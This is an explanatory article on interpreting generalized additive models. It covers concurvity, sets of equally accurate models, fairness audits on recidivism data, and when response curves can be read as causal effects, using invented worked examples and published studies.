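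A CALM can also be drawn in more than one way. The two-drug model could have a rising curve for the first drug among patients on the second, a flat one among the rest, and a single flat curve for the second drug. Swapping the drugs' roles gives different plots but the same predictions. The training procedure usually keeps only one of two such trees, since the other would add almost nothing. The paper leaves identifiability to future work.

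## Would another equally accurate model show the same curves?

Purification determines how to draw a given model's curves, but training could have produced another model with the same accuracy and different curves.

Suppose a hospital's database holds the number of prior admissions in two identical columns, and one patient's history should add 2 to the score. A model could give the two columns contributions of +2 and 0, +1 and +1, or +3 and −1. The prediction is the same each time, but +2 and 0 makes one column look irrelevant, while +3 and −1 makes it look protective. These are different functions, unlike the drawings of the two-drug model, and they would give different predictions for a patient whose two columns differed. The data contain no such patient, so testing accuracy on them cannot distinguish the three versions.

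In practice, which solution a model reaches depends on the training method. An EBM trains on each feature in turn, which would lead to roughly +1 and +1. A boosting algorithm that always picks the most useful feature could put the whole effect on one column. A penalty on squared contributions also favours +1 and +1, because their squares add up to 2 instead of 4 or 10. A neural network trained without any penalty can end up with any of the three, depending on its random starting weights.

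### Concurvity

Exact duplicates are rare, but features with overlapping information are common. The general condition is concurvity. In the definition that Zhang and colleagues use, feature i is affected if there are functions h, not all constant, for which

hᵢ(xᵢ) ≈ Σ hⱼ(xⱼ), summing over all other features j

For any number Δ, we can then add Δhᵢ to fᵢ and subtract Δhⱼ from each other curve fⱼ. The changes nearly cancel in every case, so the predictions hardly change. With the duplicated columns, if h is 1 for this patient, setting Δ = 1 changes the contributions from +2 and 0 to +3 and −1.

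A table of correlations between features can miss the problem. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, give an example in which the two features are a random number Z, spread evenly around zero, and its absolute value |Z|. The two are uncorrelated, yet a curve for Z can reproduce |Z| exactly. When the outcome depended only on |Z|, a neural additive model still used both features, and their contributions had a correlation of 0.92.

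Flexible curves make concurvity more likely. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues point out in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that a large network can find a function of one input that matches a function of another at every training point, even if the match is due to chance in the sample. The training error then stabilizes, but the separate curves do not. More data can solve this, but more flexible networks need more of it.

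Zhang and colleagues show how far apart the resulting explanations can be. They generated data from the formula

Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆) + noise

and added four other features that do not appear in it. One of them, X₃, is closely tied to X₅, because X₅ equals X₃² plus a little noise. The researchers trained neural additive models on different sets of features, five times each:

| Features in the model | Typical test error | Standard deviation |
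|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.5205 | 0.0096 |
| X₁, X₅ and X₆ | 0.5281 | 0.0123 |
| X₁, X₃ and X₆ | 0.5387 | 0.0092 |

Noise alone accounts for an error of about 0.5, so all three models are close to the best possible. But the model in the last row has no curve for X₅ and a steep curve for X₃ that roughly follows X₃⁶. The last two rows differ in error by about one standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues chose the feature sets by hand, so the simulation shows that such a pair of models can exist but doesn't show how often software would produce one.

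Not all curves are this unstable. In *The Quadrilateral Loss*, Di Cecco (2026) fitted additive models to Californian house prices using several methods, including backfitting, penalized neural networks and boosted trees. The successful methods produced similar curves, which matched closely where data were plentiful, except for correlated features. This is a single-author preprint that compares the curves on one dataset. However, Siems and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the same data when they trained a neural additive model from 60 random starting points. The curve for median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other features, changed little between runs, while the contributions of households and population largely cancelled each other out.

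### The recidivism example

Chang and colleagues compared nine ways of fitting a GAM on ten datasets from medicine, finance, retail and criminal justice, each with between 457 and 284,807 cases. The table leaves out two simple baselines, which were less accurate on average than the other methods.

| Algorithm | How it builds the curves | Average AUC | AUC, recidivism data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | Small trees, taking features in turn | 0.866 | 0.743 |
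| Sparse EBM | Small trees, most useful feature first | 0.862 | 0.745 |
| XGBoost | One-split trees, most useful feature first | 0.866 | 0.745 |
| XGBoost, dense version | One-split trees, each offered one random feature | 0.865 | 0.743 |
| FLAM | Steps, with a penalty on every jump | 0.864 | 0.742 |
| Spline | Smooth curves | 0.865 | 0.743 |
| Logistic regression | Straight lines | 0.853 | 0.727 |

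The recidivism data describe 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, of whom 46% reoffended. Apart from logistic regression, the algorithms in the table differ by at most 0.003 in AUC, while a single algorithm's AUC varies by about 0.015 between runs. The curves differ far more. The sparse EBM shows almost no effect of race, while the ordinary EBM, the spline model and FLAM all show one. For length of stay, FLAM's curve is flat and the spline's rises steeply, although Chang and colleagues consider the spline overconfident where data are scarce.

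The flat race curve means only that the sparse model adds nothing for race beyond its other terms. The model may still treat groups differently, because if another feature is correlated with race, such as postcode in Chang and colleagues' example, a sparse algorithm can use that feature to capture the difference. An auditor who looked only at the race curve would then miss a disparity that is still present in the predictions. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no easy way to judge which model is closer to the causal truth, so the larger effect in the ordinary EBM is not a measurement of bias either.

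They then checked whether sparsity harms small groups, using cross-entropy loss, which is high when a model is confident and wrong. The last column is for an ordinary EBM retrained without race.

| Group | People | Loss, EBM | Loss, sparse EBM | Change | Change when EBM lacks race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | +0.5% | +0.1% |
| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | 0.595 | +0.7% | +0.1% |
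| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Other | 343 | 0.542 | 0.550 | +1.5% | +0.3% |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | +6.5% | +6.1% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.3% | +1.4% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that sparse models can be unfair to rare groups. The figures for the two smallest groups are weak evidence for this, because each of the five runs held back 15% of the records for testing, which would include about five Asian defendants and one or two Native Americans. One unusual person could produce a change of 6%. The sparse model also did better for Native Americans.

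The census income data have larger groups, but there the sparse EBM's overall loss was 5.3% higher, so the two models were not equally good. Removing race from the ordinary EBM gives a cleaner comparison. This raised the overall loss by only 0.15%, but raised the loss for the 311 people recorded as American Indian or Eskimo by 5.6%. The result supports the worry that overall accuracy can hide a loss concentrated in a small group. It is weaker evidence against sparse algorithms, because the researchers, rather than an algorithm, removed the feature.

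### Are dense tree-based models the safer choice?

Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs, especially those that spread effects over many features. They argue that sparse models can hide effects and neglect small groups, while smooth models miss sharp patterns such as the anomalies in the intensive-care data.

The sparsity test starts with a model's intercept and adds its terms back one at a time, each time adding the one that reduces the error most. If a few terms restore most of the accuracy, the model is sparse. The resulting "feature density" score runs from near 0 for an extremely sparse model to about 50 for a dense one. On average the EBM scores 20.4 and the sparse EBM 16.2. On the recidivism data, however, the spline model (17.3) and FLAM (17.2) are almost as sparse as the sparse EBM (17.0), and both show an effect of race. A model's overall density is therefore a poor guide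 to whether it hides a particular feature.

Chang and colleagues also measured how well each algorithm recovers known curves. They used the same artificial outcomes on which the tree-based models' curves had shown false jumps in blood pressure. They tested five kinds of curve and took each algorithm's worst score, on a scale where the best algorithm gets 100 and the worst gets 0. Averaged over six datasets, these worst scores were 53.8 for FLAM, 52.2 for XGBoost, 38.1 for the EBM and 35.1 for the spline. FLAM did clearly better than the EBM, although it is neither tree-based nor dense.

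The overall recommendation rests on adding up ranks for six properties. One of the six is feature density, which Chang and colleagues count as a merit. Leaving it out changes the winner:

| Sum of ranks (lower is better) | EBM | XGBoost | FLAM | Spline | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 12.5 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 25.5 |
| Without feature density | 11.5 | 9 | 12 | 19.5 | 23 |

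Density is probably a merit in an audit, since a dense model is more likely to show a weak effect that somebody can then investigate. For recovering the true curves, though, XGBoost did best in these tests, and FLAM matched or beat the EBM. The work came out of an internship at Microsoft Research, and Caruana, a co-author, helped to develop the EBM. The results are published in enough detail to check, and the broader finding that equally accurate algorithms produce different curves doesn't depend on the ranking.

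### Penalizing correlated curves

Siems and colleagues try to remove the ambiguity during training. They add a penalty to the usual prediction error:

total = prediction error + λ × average of |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))| over all pairs of features

Corr is the ordinary correlation between two features' contributions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If no two sets of contributions are correlated, none can be a combination of the others, which rules out exact concurvity.

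In their simplest test, the outcome equalled the first of two features. The penalty made no difference when the features were independent. When their correlation was 0.9, the penalized model usually relied on the correct one, and when they were identical, it relied on one of them at random. On the California housing data, the penalty cut the average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05, and feature importances varied less from run to run. The typical test error rose from about 0.58 to 0.64, a loss of roughly a third of the advantage over linear regression that Agarwal and colleagues measured for neural additive models on these data.

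Siems and colleagues consider the steadier importances a clear gain. But for correlated pairs, such as longitude and latitude, the importances fell into two clusters, with some runs relying mainly on one feature and others on its partner. Zhang and colleagues object that the choice between the two features is arbitrary, so a single tidy model can give the false impression that only one matters.

Zhang and colleagues also object that uncorrelated contributions can still depend on each other. They trained penalized models on data from the function min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, where x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9. As λ increased, the correlation between the contributions fell, but a nonlinear dependence remained. The function contains an interaction that the models had no term for, so concurvity may not be the only problem here. In the clearer example with Z and |Z|, the two sets of contributions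 had a correlation of only −0.03 after training with the penalty, but one was approximately the absolute value of the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest penalizing all forms of dependence instead.

Pfeuffer and colleagues raise the deeper problem that decorrelating the contributions changes what the curves mean. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂, and the two features have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8. The true contributions then have the same correlation. With straight-line terms, the only way to bring it to zero is to drop a feature, such as x₂. The penalty would then replace the correct model with 1.8x₁, which still explains 90% of the variance but gives x₁ nearly twice its true slope.

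### The set of good models

Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts many good models instead of one. The Rashomon set is the set of all models that perform almost as well as the best one. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) approximates this set for GAMs whose curves are step functions. The loss combines prediction error with penalties on the height and number of the steps, and in most of the experiments a model counts as good if its loss is at most 1% above the lowest possible.

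Once the positions of the steps are fixed, only their heights can vary, and the good models form a region that is roughly an ellipsoid:

(ω − ω_c)ᵀ Q (ω − ω_c) ≤ 1

ω is the list of all step heights, ω_c is the centre of the ellipsoid, and the matrix Q determines its shape. In directions where the ellipsoid is long, the heights can change a lot with little loss of accuracy. Concurvity creates such directions. The software starts from the curvature of the loss around the best model. It then enlarges the ellipsoid as far as it can while keeping nearly all of it inside the true set.

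Refitting a model on resampled data, the usual source of error bars, explores the set of equally accurate models poorly. Zhong and colleagues built ellipsoids from resampled EBMs to approximate this set, but the match was poor because the refitted models were often too similar. Error bars can therefore be narrow even when many equally good models have different curves.

The whole set of good models gives a range for each feature's importance, from its lowest value in any of them to its highest. In a diabetes dataset, blood glucose stayed important even in the good model that relied on it least, and its curve rose almost steadily both in that model and in the one that relied on it most. The blood pressure curve was less certain. It jumped at about 60, but the set also contained a model whose curve fell throughout.

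Zhong and colleagues also examined the dip near 330 in the curve for the P/F ratio, the measure of lung function in the intensive-care data. Of 10,000 models sampled from the ellipsoid, 7,012 had a downward jump there, and some of the others had an upward one. This 70% is a share of the ellipsoid's volume, not the probability that the dip is real. The bin holds only 0.012% of the patients, about three in a dataset of 24,500, so its height hardly affects the loss. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier explanation that hospital data had a large group of patients at the filled-in average, since that group would fix the height firmly. Perhaps the bin lies next to the one with the filled-in values, or Zhong and colleagues prepared the data differently.

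*Rashomon* methods have since spread to other models and uses. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) averages the response curves of all near-optimal models and adds an interval showing how much they vary. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) criticizes this kind of summary for presenting disagreement as uncertainty around a single explanation. If half of the good models had a rising curve and half a falling one, the average would be flat and match none of the models. Plotting the individual curves avoids this problem, but Zhong and colleagues wonder how anyone could take in so many models. *VAR* (2025) proposes a visual tool for comparing them.

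The set is also becoming easier to compute. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering almost all of it for decision trees, with far less time and memory than earlier methods. The size of the set still depends on the problem. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noise in the world allows many good models to exist. If so, conflicting curves would be more likely for outcomes that are hard to predict, such as reoffending.

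### Which statements survive

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) propose keeping only the statements that hold for all good models. They trained five neural networks on artificial data and explained each network's prediction for a case in which two features, x₁ and x₂, were equally important by design. x₂ ranked higher in four networks and x₁ in the other. Averaging the ranks puts x₂ first, although the network that favoured x₁ was the second most accurate. Laberge and colleagues leave x₁ and x₂ unranked relative to each other and keep the rankings shared by all five networks, in which both features matter more than x₃, and x₃ matters more than x₄. Their method also covers additive regression.

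Equally accurate models often agree about a group of correlated features while disagreeing about its members. The contributions of the two identical columns add up to +2 in every version. Near-duplicates show a similar pattern. In a linear model of two standardized features with a correlation of 0.98, the range of each slope across the good models is five times as wide as the range of their sum. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) found such a pair in a collection of sparse linear models, where feature 599 could replace feature 600 with a similar importance. Counting how often each feature appears would understate the importance of both, since a model needs only one of them.

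A prediction can be tested in the same way. *ElliCE* (2026) uses an ellipsoid to check whether a change that would win a rejected applicant approval from one model would also win it from all the other good ones. The lowest score that any of them gives is

θ̂ᵀx − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x)

where θ̂ holds the best model's weights, x the applicant's changed features, ε the tolerated increase in loss, and H the curvature of the loss. If this is still above the threshold for approval, the answer survives. That isn't guaranteed even when the models are equally accurate overall. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) notes that if a classifier is wrong in 10% of cases, an equally accurate one may disagree with it in up to 20%.

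In the recidivism example, the sparse EBM's loss is 0.5% above that of the ordinary EBM, so both would pass a 1% limit on prediction error. Neither the claim that race has no effect nor the effect size in the ordinary EBM holds in both models. An auditor can still compare each group's average predictions in both models, because those averages also reflect the features correlated with race.

The result depends on the chosen tolerance, the type of model and the available features. A wider tolerance or a richer type of model can only add good models, so fewer statements hold for all of them. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) extends the importance ranges to data in which a relevant variable is missing.

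Agreement also has limits as evidence. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) treats curves that are consistent across the set of models as strong evidence of a stable feature of the underlying phenomenon, and divergent curves as a sign that the data do not settle the question. Consistency does make it less likely that a pattern comes from one algorithm. But all the models learn from the same records, so they can agree on a pattern like the lower risk for asthmatics with pneumonia.

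## Do the curves and contributions show cause and effect?

A pattern that every accurate model shares, such as the lower risk for asthmatics with pneumonia, is useful for prediction as long as the patients and their care stay the same. Whether anyone can act on it is a separate matter. Someone looking at a curve or a bar may have any of these questions in mind:

- An edit: how does the score change if somebody types a different value into the model?
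- A comparison: how do outcomes differ between people who differ in this feature but have the same values for the model's other features?
- An intervention: how would the outcome change if somebody changed the feature in the world?

An additive display shows exactly how the model's prediction changes when you edit an input. If the model fits well, the display also shows how outcomes differ between cases with different input values. A good fit takes enough data and a relationship that the model's terms can represent. The display shows the effect of an intervention only under further assumptions about what causes what, and neither the display nor the model's accuracy is evidence for those assumptions.

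When a model overfits, changing a feature's value can change the prediction even if the feature is unrelated to the outcome. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, trained a boosted-tree model on 20 columns of random numbers to predict another, unrelated column. The training set was small and the model picked up chance patterns in it, so its predictions depended on the columns although the outcome did not. The problem was visible on new data, where scrambling a column's values did not make the predictions any worse.

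New data of the same kind cannot show how a comparison differs from the effect of an intervention, because nobody intervened in those data either. Fuhr, Berens and Papies (2024), in *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning*, warn that off-the-shelf prediction methods do not usually give unbiased estimates of causal effects. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that the bar charts for black-box models can be read as causal only under assumptions that their users rarely state.

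### A hospital with intensive care

Several different numbers can correctly describe the same feature. For example, in a hypothetical hospital, doctors send nearly all patients with a certain chronic condition to intensive care.

| Patients | Share in intensive care | Deaths without it | Deaths with it | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 10% | 5% | 9.0% |
| With the condition | 95% | 20% | 6% | 6.7% |

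The last column is a weighted average. For ordinary patients it is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9%, and for the others it is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 6% = 6.7%. For simplicity, the example assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike and that, within each group, the doctors' choice doesn't depend on how ill a patient is.

The hospital computes its risk score on arrival, so the model has no column for treatment. It can learn only the overall death rates, which are −2.31 and −2.63 in log-odds. The condition's term therefore steps down by 0.32, as if the condition cut the odds of death by 27%. Without intensive care, the condition raises deaths from 10% to 20%, a step of +0.81, which multiplies the odds by 2.25. If everyone got intensive care, the step would be +0.19. The right figure depends on the decision:

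| Decision | Figure to use |
|---|---|
| Forecast deaths under present care | −0.32 |
| Choose who can safely do without intensive care | +0.81 |
| Forecast the difference if all patients got intensive care | +0.19 |
| Choose who gets the last intensive-care bed | Deaths prevented per 100 patients: 14 with the condition, 5 without |

A manager who used the −0.32 to decide who needs less care would harm patients. If patients with the condition lost their priority and only 20% of them got intensive care, their death rate would rise from 6.7% to 17.2%.

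Yet −0.32 is correct, and in this simple hospital it is even a causal effect. If a drug cured the condition just before the doctors assigned beds, the cured patients would lose their priority and their death rate would rise to 9%. "The effect of the condition" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify what happens to treatment.

The model contains no information about the last decision in the table. It ranks patients by their risk under current care, and patients without the condition rank higher, even though a bed saves almost three times as many lives among patients with the condition.

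Adding a column for treatment would only partly help. A model without pair terms would give the condition a single step, somewhere between +0.19 and +0.81. A pair term for condition and treatment, shown as a heat map, could represent both values. But the hospital would then have to enter a planned treatment for each new arrival. In practice, doctors also tend to choose intensive care for the sickest patients, which would make the treatment look less useful than it is.

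### Effects that pass through another feature

Intensive care is a mediator in this example, meaning a variable through which a feature influences the outcome. Whether the model includes the mediator changes the curve of the feature behind it. A smaller invented example makes the arithmetic easy to follow:

blood pressure = 2 × weight − exercise

weight = starting weight − 0.5 × exercise

A model with columns for weight and exercise finds a slope of −1 for exercise. If the model has no column for weight, the second formula takes its place in the first:

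blood pressure = 2 × starting weight − 1 × exercise − 1 × exercise

Leaving weight out of the model changes the slope for exercise from −1 to −2. The slope of −1 is the difference in blood pressure between two people of equal weight when one exercises a unit more. The slope of −2 also includes the effect of the weight a person loses by exercising. Anyone deciding whether to exercise needs the −2, even though the model that includes weight predicts blood pressure more accurately.

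In a bar chart from the model with both columns, part of the benefit of exercise appears in the weight bar. If a person exercises two units more than before, the exercise bar moves by −2. Their weight also falls by one unit, which moves the weight bar by another −2.

For weight, the situation is reversed. Exercise influences both weight and blood pressure, so it is a confounder, and a model that leaves it out gives weight too much credit. If exercise accounts for half of the variation in weight, the slope for weight rises from 2 to 3:

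| Columns in the model | Slope for exercise | Slope for weight |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise and weight | −1, effect at a fixed weight | +2, full effect |
| Exercise only | −2, full effect | |
| Weight only | | +3, inflated by exercise |

No single row contains the full effect of both features. Epidemiologists call the resulting mistake the "Table 2 fallacy", a term that *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* traces to a 2013 article by Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland. Medical papers commonly describe their participants in the first table and list all the adjusted coefficients of a regression in the second. Readers then take each coefficient as the same kind of effect, although the regression adjusts every variable for the same set of others, which may be right for one variable and wrong for another. *Reflection on modern methods* concludes that estimating the effect of a different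 feature generally requires a different model.

An overview that plots all of an additive model's curves side by side on one vertical scale is much like the "Table 2" of an epidemiology paper, which lists a regression's adjusted coefficients together. The curves are more flexible than coefficients, but they still don't show which features are confounders and which are mediators.

*Toward New Directions in Human Biology* advises researchers who study one exposure not to interpret the coefficients of its confounders at all. Since confounders influence the exposure, their own coefficients hold fixed something that lies downstream of them. This can do more than hide part of an effect. It can also reverse its sign, as a change to the blood pressure example shows. Let the starting weight come entirely from an inherited trait that nobody has recorded, and let each unit of the trait also add 3 to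 blood pressure directly:

blood pressure = 2 × weight − exercise + 3 × trait

weight = trait − 0.5 × exercise

The second formula means that the trait equals weight + 0.5 × exercise. Putting this into the first gives

blood pressure = 5 × weight + 0.5 × exercise

The model now estimates that exercise raises blood pressure. Among people of the same weight, those who exercise more must also have more of the trait, because otherwise they would weigh less. Weight is a collider, meaning that exercise and the trait both influence it, and holding it fixed creates a link between them. A model without weight still estimates the full effect correctly, at −2, as long as the trait doesn't influence how much people exercise.

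### Confounding and selection

Confounding is the most familiar reason why a comparison differs from an intervention. Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *ConfoundingSHAP*, give the example of a cancer drug that improves survival but that doctors prescribe mostly to patients with advanced disease. With invented figures and equal numbers of patients at each stage, it might look like this:

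| Stage | Share who get the drug | Survival without it | Survival with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 80% | 85% |
| Late | 80% | 30% | 40% |

The drug helps at both stages. But four-fifths of the patients who take it have late-stage disease, so only 49% of patients who take the drug survive, compared with 70% of those who do not. Brockschmidt and colleagues define the bias as the observed difference minus the causal one. The observed difference is −21 percentage points and the average causal effect is +7.5 points, so the bias is −28.5 points.

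An additive model would give the drug a term of −0.89 in log-odds without a column for stage, and about +0.4 with one. The plot for the drug looks equally tidy in both models, and collecting more patients without recording their stage would only narrow the error bars around the wrong value.

Adding columns doesn't always bring the estimate closer to the truth. Brockschmidt and colleagues point out that the biases from two missing confounders can cancel, so a model can have zero bias without adjusting for everything it should. Adding only one of the two would then make the estimate worse.

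Selection into the dataset can produce a false effect even without such a common cause. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people with a chronic condition and 1,000 without it all have pneumonia. Half of each group have mild cases and 2% of them die, while the other half have severe cases and 20% of them die. The condition doesn't affect survival. The hospital admits everyone with the condition as a precaution. It also admits all the severe cases among people without the condition, but only a fifth of the mild ones.

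Of the 1,000 admitted patients with the condition, 110 (11%) die. Of the 600 admitted without it, 102 (17%) die. A model trained on the hospital's records would give the condition a term of −0.51, although the condition has no effect on the risk of death. Adding a column for severity would remove the false effect in this example, because the death rates at each level of severity are the same in both groups. If nobody recorded severity, nobody could detect the problem from the hospital's records alone. Lenders face the same difficulty, because they see repayments only on the loans they granted.

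### Why a step can shrink in log-odds

In a classifier, even a feature with no confounders, no mediators and no selection problem can have a different curve when another column is missing. Take a treatment that doctors assign by tossing a coin and that adds exactly 1.0 to every patient's log-odds of recovery. A second feature, unrelated to the treatment, adds −2 for half of the patients and +2 for the other half. With an intercept of zero, the probabilities of recovery are:

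| Second feature | Without treatment | With treatment | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| +2 | 88.1% | 95.3% | 7.2 |
| Average of both | 50.0% | 61.1% | 11.1 |

A model that lacks the second feature can fit only the averages. In log-odds these are 0 and 0.45, so the treatment's step shrinks from 1.0 to 0.45 although its effect on each patient is unchanged.

Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility. It comes from the bend in the curve that links log-odds to probability, so a regression that models a numerical outcome without transforming it does not have it. Both steps are causal, but the 1.0 applies within each half of the patients and the 0.45 applies to the two halves combined. The discrepancy disappears in percentage points, because the average gain across the two halves equals the gain for the whole population.

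If adding a strong predictor to a classifier makes the other curves steeper, that alone is not evidence that the earlier model suffered from confounding. Two studies can also report steps of different sizes in the curve for the same treatment just because one recorded more information about its patients. Comparing average predicted probabilities avoids this problem.

### When does a curve show an effect?

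Trevor Hastie, who helped to invent GAMs, found a direct connection between a common plot and a formula for causal effects. He and Qingyuan Zhao describe it in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (2021). The plot is the partial dependence plot. As *Random forest versus logistic regression* explains, it shows the average prediction when one feature has the value x in every case and the other features keep their recorded values:

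PD(x) = (1/N) × Σ F(x, other features of case i), summing over all N cases

F is the model's prediction. The causal formula is Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment, which gives the expected outcome Y if somebody sets a feature A to the value a for everyone:

E[Y if A is set to a] = Σ P(L = l) × E[Y | A = a, L = l], summing over all values l

L stands for the variables to adjust for, P(L = l) is the share of people with the values l, and the last factor is the average outcome among people with both a and l. If the model predicts that average accurately and its other features are the variables in L, the two formulas compute the same quantity.

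In the cancer drug example, L is the stage of the disease. Survival would be 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 40% = 62.5% if everyone took the drug and 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55% if no one did. The drug's true effect is therefore +7.5 percentage points, whereas the raw comparison gave −21.

Molnar and colleagues mention that a GAM provides partial dependence plots without extra work. When one feature is fixed at x and the score is averaged over the data, the other centred terms average to zero, which leaves the intercept plus f(x). The response curve is therefore the partial dependence plot of the score, shifted by a constant. If the feature also appears in pair terms, the reader has to add the average height of each heat map at x, taken over all patients. To get the effect on a population's risk from a classifier, the analyst has to average the predicted probabilities instead of reading the curve, for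 the same reason that 1.0 turned into 0.45.

A causal reading of a curve thus depends on whether the model's other features are a suitable L. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* gives the first two conditions in the list below. The rest come from the problems described above and the usual assumptions of causal inference.

1. None of the other features is a consequence of this one. Weight fails this condition when the question is about exercise.
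2. The other features block every back-door path, which is a chain of causes that starts with an arrow into this feature and leads to the outcome. In practice this means that no important confounder is missing.
3. Entry into the dataset does not depend on both the feature and some other influence on the outcome, unless the model adjusts for that influence.
4. People with every combination of the other features occur at each value of this one. If no early-stage patient ever got the drug, the model would have to guess their survival from other patients.
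5. The value corresponds to a definite action. Losing ten kilos through exercise and losing them through illness give the same entry for weight but not the same health.
6. The fitted curve is accurate. A boosting algorithm that splits shared signal between correlated features may credit a drug with part of what belongs to the stage of the disease, even though the model has a column for stage.

Analysts can examine the fourth condition in the data and test parts of the sixth. Checking the others requires knowing how the data were produced. The conditions must also hold for each curve separately, and they can hardly hold for all the curves in a large model. In the pneumonia model, for example, blood tests and X-ray findings are partly consequences of a patient's age and chronic diseases. A causal reading is most plausible for a single feature that the researchers chose in advance, in a model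 whose other columns all describe the situation before that feature took its value. A randomized treatment is the best case because random assignment has no confounders.

*Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* applies the same idea to systems whose causal network is known. For each feature in such a system, an analyst can choose which variables to adjust for before plotting that feature's effect.

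Some methods address the sixth condition by using machine learning more carefully. The best-known is double machine learning, which Fuhr and colleagues tested. In its simplest form, one model predicts the outcome from the confounders and another predicts the treatment from the same confounders. The method then relates the unexplained part of the outcome to the unexplained part of the treatment. It trains the models on one portion of the data and uses the rest to estimate the effect, so that overfitting does not bias the estimate.

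In simulations, double machine learning adjusted well for confounders with curved relationships if the models inside it were flexible enough. It did not help with confounders that nobody had recorded or with columns that should have been left out of the model. Fuhr and colleagues also cite a test at Facebook, where experiments had already measured the effect of advertisements. Double machine learning came closer to the experimental results than a naive comparison did, but it did not match them because Facebook had not recorded all the information it used to decide who saw the advertisements.

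### Fitting curves along a causal graph

If one model can't give the full effect of every feature, an alternative is to fit several. In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, Zapata Gonzalez (2026) proposes starting with a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. The software then fits a separate GAM for each variable with arrows pointing into it, using only that variable's direct causes as features.

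The blood pressure example would use one GAM to predict weight from exercise and another to predict blood pressure from weight and exercise. To estimate the effect of more exercise, the software raises exercise by one unit, computes the new weight and passes both values to the second GAM. The result is the full effect of −2. An ordinary GAM with the same two features would keep the old weight and return −1. Plain prediction does not require computing weight, because the software can use a person's recorded weight and avoid adding the first GAM's error to the second's.

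Zapata Gonzalez tested this on a simulated factory that records five quantities for each batch: batch size, material, number of workers, productivity and energy use. Energy use depends directly on batch size and productivity. The number of workers doesn't affect energy use, but the two are correlated because larger batches have more workers and use more energy. He trained models on 8,000 batches, used them to predict how much energy the factory would use if every batch had 300 units, and compared their predictions with the true answer from the simulation. The table gives each model's total error as a percentage of total energy use. The formula search, also called symbolic regression, looks for a short equation that fits the data.

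| Model | Error on ordinary new batches | Error on the 300-unit question |
|---|---|---|
| GAM with all variables | 0.22% | 10.2% |
| GAMs along the graph | 0.15% | 0.41% |
| Formula search with all variables | 0.75% | 42.4% |
| Formula search along the graph | 0.14% | 0.34% |

All four models predict ordinary batches almost perfectly, so a standard accuracy test does not reveal the large differences in the last column. The formula search with all variables produced an equation that contained only productivity and the number of workers, so setting batch size to 300 did not change its prediction. The ordinary GAM had intricate curves for material and workers, neither of which directly affects energy use. Those curves disappeared when the GAM for energy could use only the direct causes of energy use.

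In this test, the ordinary models had misleading curves, and their inputs combined the new batch size with old values for everything else, including quantities that the new size would have changed. The results don't show how much of the 10.2% comes from each problem.

The advantage of the GAMs fitted along the graph was much smaller on four published benchmark datasets, which were also simulated. Their median error on intervention questions was 104.7%, compared with 112.3% for the ordinary GAM. A model that predicted zero for every case on the normalized scale would score 100% on this measure, so neither kind of GAM was much use for interventions on the typical benchmark. The factory results support Zapata Gonzalez's statement that the causal models enable "reliable what-if analysis" better than these results do.

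In all the tests, the software received the true graph. Real graphs come from experts, from algorithms that search for causal structure under their own assumptions, or from both, and nobody can fully verify them. Zapata Gonzalez did not test what happens when the graph is wrong and names this as a limitation. In the blood pressure example, if heavier people exercise less because of their weight, and exercise has no influence on weight, then the arrow between the two is reversed and the full effect of exercise on blood pressure is −1, not −2. With straight-line relationships and normally distributed noise, both graphs fit the same records equally well.

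Zapata Gonzalez argues that even an uncertain graph is better than none because others can see and dispute its assumptions. A doctor can object to an arrow from exercise to weight, but an ordinary GAM's overview has no such arrows. The approach requires more models, one for each variable that has causes in the graph.

### What should one person change?

The gap between an edit and an intervention matters most when somebody uses a bar chart as advice. In an invented credit model, an applicant needs a score of at least zero and gets −0.6:

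| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Intercept | +0.9 |
| Length of credit history | −0.9 |
| Savings | −0.4 |
| Income | −0.2 |

Length of credit history has the longest bar, but the applicant can increase it only by waiting. A bar shows how far the applicant is from the average. It gives little information about how much the applicant could change that feature, how hard that would be, or what else would change at the same time.

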